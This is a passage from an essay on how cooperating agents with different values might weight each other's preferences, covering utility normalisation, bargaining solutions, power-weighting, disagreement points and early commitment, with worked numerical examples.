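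One common method, range normalisation, assigns every agent's worst outcome the same low number, such as 0, and every agent's best outcome the same high number, such as 100. Oesterheld describes two equally powerful agents, here called Rosa and Sam, whom this method would treat very differently. Rosa strongly wants a state of affairs that is hardly ever attainable, and cares little about anything else. Sam divides all states of the world into good and bad, and most decisions affect which he gets.

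Suppose Rosa and Sam are equally likely to make a certain decision. There is a 1 per cent chance that it could bring about Rosa's favourite state, which is worth 100 points to her, with nothing at stake for Sam. Otherwise, the decision can give either 2 points to Rosa or 100 to Sam. If each would decide in their own favour, Rosa can expect 1.49 points and Sam 49.5. If they agree to maximise the sum of their points, Sam gets his way whenever he has anything at stake, so he can expect 99 points and Rosa only 1.

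Rosa would do better to refuse, although other deals would benefit both her and Sam. In one, she would get her favourite state whenever it was attainable and have her way in two-fifths of the other cases. She could then expect about 1.8 points, and Sam about 59.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead propose variance normalisation in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). This method rescales every agent's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. They argue that this is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. If one agent wants just one of a hundred equally likely outcomes and another would be happy with any of fifty, range normalisation counts a success for either of them equally. Variance normalisation counts the first agent's success about five times as much, which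 makes up for how few outcomes satisfy that agent.

Variance normalisation still wouldn't help Rosa. If she and Sam are equally likely to get their way, it multiplies her numbers by about seven relative to his, so her usual 2 points count as 14, still far below his 100. In a simpler case from Treutlein, one agent can give up 1 unit to provide another with 3, and the other can do nothing useful in return. Their utilities have equal variance, so maximising the normalised sum requires the gift, which leaves the giver worse off than without any compromise. Treutlein concludes that cooperators should choose how to divide the gains directly, as in Nash's solution, and work out the weights afterwards.

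The search for a natural scale has not gone well. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018) describes its author's attempt with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, and reports that in a certain sense the work failed. Oesterheld observes that if a distant cooperator accepts a scale because it benefits from it, this is hardly evidence that the agents who would lose by that scale will accept it too.

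### The beggar and the millionaire

Even with a perfect scale, cooperators would have to decide how much weight to give each party. Oesterheld imagines a compromise between a beggar and a millionaire who want different things. If the compromise weights their preferences equally, the millionaire must devote half her resources to the beggar's wishes and gets very little back.

Suppose she has 999 units of resources and he has 1. Each has a few things the other could use better, so together they could have the equivalent of 1,010.

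| Terms | Millionaire | Beggar |
|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 999 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 505 | 505 |
| Equal gains | 1,004 | 6 |
| Gains in proportion to resources | 1,008.99 | 1.01 |

The millionaire would refuse equal shares, because she would lose almost half of what she has. Equal gains would benefit them both. Oesterheld starts from equal gains because they make the compromise equally attractive to everyone. This standard still requires comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, but a mistake would only affect how they divide the gains, and both would still gain something.

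He then suggests that gains should probably reflect the resources each value system contributes. Otherwise an agent with a common goal may have little reason to join, since the compromise serves that goal even if the agent stays out. With this change, the beggar gains a hundredth of a unit.

Treutlein raises a similar question about people who share a goal. Suppose Ann and Ben want the same thing, Cal wants something else, and the three have a surplus to divide between the two goals. Nash's solution gives Ann and Ben's goal two-thirds, because that split maximizes the product of the three people's gains. Gauthier's rule gives it half, because then all three concede the same fraction of the most they could gain. Treutlein thinks the equal split is wrong, because Ann and Ben get no more for their goal than one person would.

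Stuart Armstrong argued for taking power into account in *Gains from trade* (2013). He imagined a negotiation between the New Republic, which spans a galaxy, and a slug that owns at most one leaf. If their preferences had equal weight, much of the galaxy's industry would go towards pleasing the slug. Armstrong doubted that this was fair, because the Republic already combines the preferences of countless individuals.

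His solution was to scale each party's utility by how much it would gain from controlling the other's decisions. The millionaire would gain 1 unit by controlling the beggar, and the beggar would gain 999 by controlling her, so each unit counts 999 times as much when it goes to her. If they both value every unit equally and maximise the sum of their scaled utilities, she also gets the beggar's only unit. In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out that when two such parties are almost equal, the one that starts with slightly more gets everything.

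Armstrong replied that an agent that doesn't know whom it will meet can expect to gain more from such deals than it loses. He also accepted that the parties could exclude any deal that made one of them worse off. Another commenter objected that most agents, and certainly beggars, have a rough idea of how strong they are compared with those they are likely to meet.

### Leaving someone out

Terms can guarantee everyone a gain only relative to a disagreement point. Cooperators in ECL never negotiate, and Treutlein finds it unclear what would count as having no agreement. The natural choice is again the threat-free baseline, in which everyone pursues only their own goals. But with this baseline, some parties could still cooperate among themselves and ignore the rest.

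In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents can each produce 3 units for their own goal. We can call them Ann, Ben and Cal again, but this time they have three different goals. Ann and Ben could each instead produce 2.5 units for both of their goals, or 2 units for all three. Cal can produce at most half a unit for each of the others, and he would have to give up all 3 of his own to do it. If everyone bargains together, Nash's solution gives Ann and Ben about 4.33 each and Cal 5.67. But Ann and Ben can get 5 each by cooperating without him, which leaves him with the 3 units he makes for himself.

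In the first example, Cal is no worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In the second, he loses heavily because he had benefited from what Ann and Ben did when they acted alone.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts alone | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| All three cooperate | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Ann and Ben cooperate without Cal | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Everyone would prefer the second row to the first, but Ann and Ben do even better without Cal. No plan gives Ann and Ben 8 each and also leaves Cal with the 15 he started with. If cooperators must protect that starting point, Ann and Ben have reason to stop cooperating with Cal. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the starting point as the disagreement point.

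He suggests measuring each party's gains from the least it could be left with if the others made whatever deals suited them. In this example, that lowers Cal's baseline from 15 to 5. Nash's solution would then give Ann and Ben 7 each and Cal 11. Ann and Ben could still get 8 each by leaving, so the new baseline doesn't even keep the group together.

Ann and Ben might hesitate to exclude Cal if they thought that doing so was evidence that other agents would exclude them. But like the cooperators who skipped the bears on the donation ladder, they could choose a rule they expect will never exclude them, such as one that leaves out anyone who takes more than they contribute.

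### What neutrality requires

A defender could say that none of this shows bias between values. If the beggar and the millionaire swapped goals and kept their money, the same shares would go to the same people. A saint with 999 units would get the same terms as a sadist with 999 units. Perhaps this is all that neutrality requires, and a rule that helped the beggar because he was poor would itself add a moral premise.

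The alternatives to weighting by resources are also biased. If each value system has equal weight, a goal that a billion people share counts for no more than a goal that one person holds. If each individual has equal weight, agents that can easily copy themselves can outvote everyone else, as some of Bostrom's voting schemes would allow. Weighting by resources avoids both problems and roughly preserves what each goal would have achieved without a compromise. Treutlein also sees a kind of fairness in preventing anyone from gaining a lot while contributing very little.

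This is a good defence of power-weighting as a strategy. The millionaire doesn't need to believe that she deserves her 999 units, only that nobody can make her share them. But the claim that the present distribution of power is fair would also be a moral premise, and the beggar has no reason to accept it.

A rule that ignores what agents want can also favour some goals in practice, because agents with certain goals tend to become powerful. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to acquire every planet it can reach, while one that wants to tend a garden has little use for a second planet. If they meet after a thousand years, a rule that weights agents by their resources will give far more weight to paperclips than to gardens. A cow has no resources, so the rule gives its wish to avoid pain no weight of its own.

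### What the strong would accept

The weak therefore face a dilemma. Suppose two parties can have a total of $T$ units if they cooperate, and the stronger would have $d$ without the weaker. The stronger has reason to agree only if its own share is at least $d$, so the weaker can get at most

$$T-d.$$

The most the beggar can get is 1,010 minus 999, or 11 units. If he needs 20 to survive, no terms can both keep him alive and give a self-interested millionaire a reason to accept. Giving his preferences more weight doesn't help, because she can reject the deal, and reducing their weight until she agrees leaves him to starve. The planet's inhabitants have no surplus to offer the visitors, so the most they can get is zero.

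Oesterheld's advice to commit to the weights early may offer a way out. He illustrates it with two people who will each receive a remote control for a distant cake machine. One likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. The machine makes only one flavour, and they don't yet know which. Each will be able to press one button, either to get one cake or to send the other person 1.2 cakes.

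Suppose a cake is worth 2 points to someone who prefers its flavour and 1 point to someone who doesn't. If both people keep their own cake, each gets 1.5 points on average. If they agree in advance on equal weights, the person who turns out to prefer the flavour gets all 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4 points, and the other gets nothing, so each gets 2.2 points on average. If they wait until they know the flavour and then give each other cake, the average is only 1.8. Both therefore do best on average by committing early, although the one who ends up with nothing will regret it.

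Gloor doubts that this would work in ECL, because most people already have some idea of whether their values would benefit from such a commitment. If someone commits because she expects to be on the winning side, her choice is poor evidence that those who expect to lose will commit too. The millionaire, who knows how rich she is, has even less reason to commit.

The dilemma is less severe if the strong party's goals have sharply diminishing returns. Treutlein considers this possibility, which the engineer Eric Drexler has called "Paretotopia". Suppose a strong civilisation controls 999 distant regions and a weak one controls a single region, each with a billion units of resources. In every region, each side gets 0 points if one unit is devoted to its goal, and 1 more point for each tenfold increase. If they don't cooperate, the strong side gets 9 points in each of its regions, or 8,991 in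 total, and the weak side gets 9.

Now suppose that both sides devote 99 per cent of every region to the strong side's goal and 1 per cent to the weak side's. The strong side's total rises to about 8,996 points, because it loses very little in its own regions and gains almost 9 points in the weak side's region. The weak side's total rises from 9 points to 7,000. If their choices are closely enough correlated, both sides have reason to follow this plan, even though one is 999 times as powerful as the other.

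The strong side would have no such reason to share if it valued every unit of resources equally, as a paperclip maximiser might. If it shared, it would give up the equivalent of almost ten regions and get back less than one. If the weak side controlled no regions, even a strong side with sharply diminishing returns would lose about 4 points by sharing and gain nothing.
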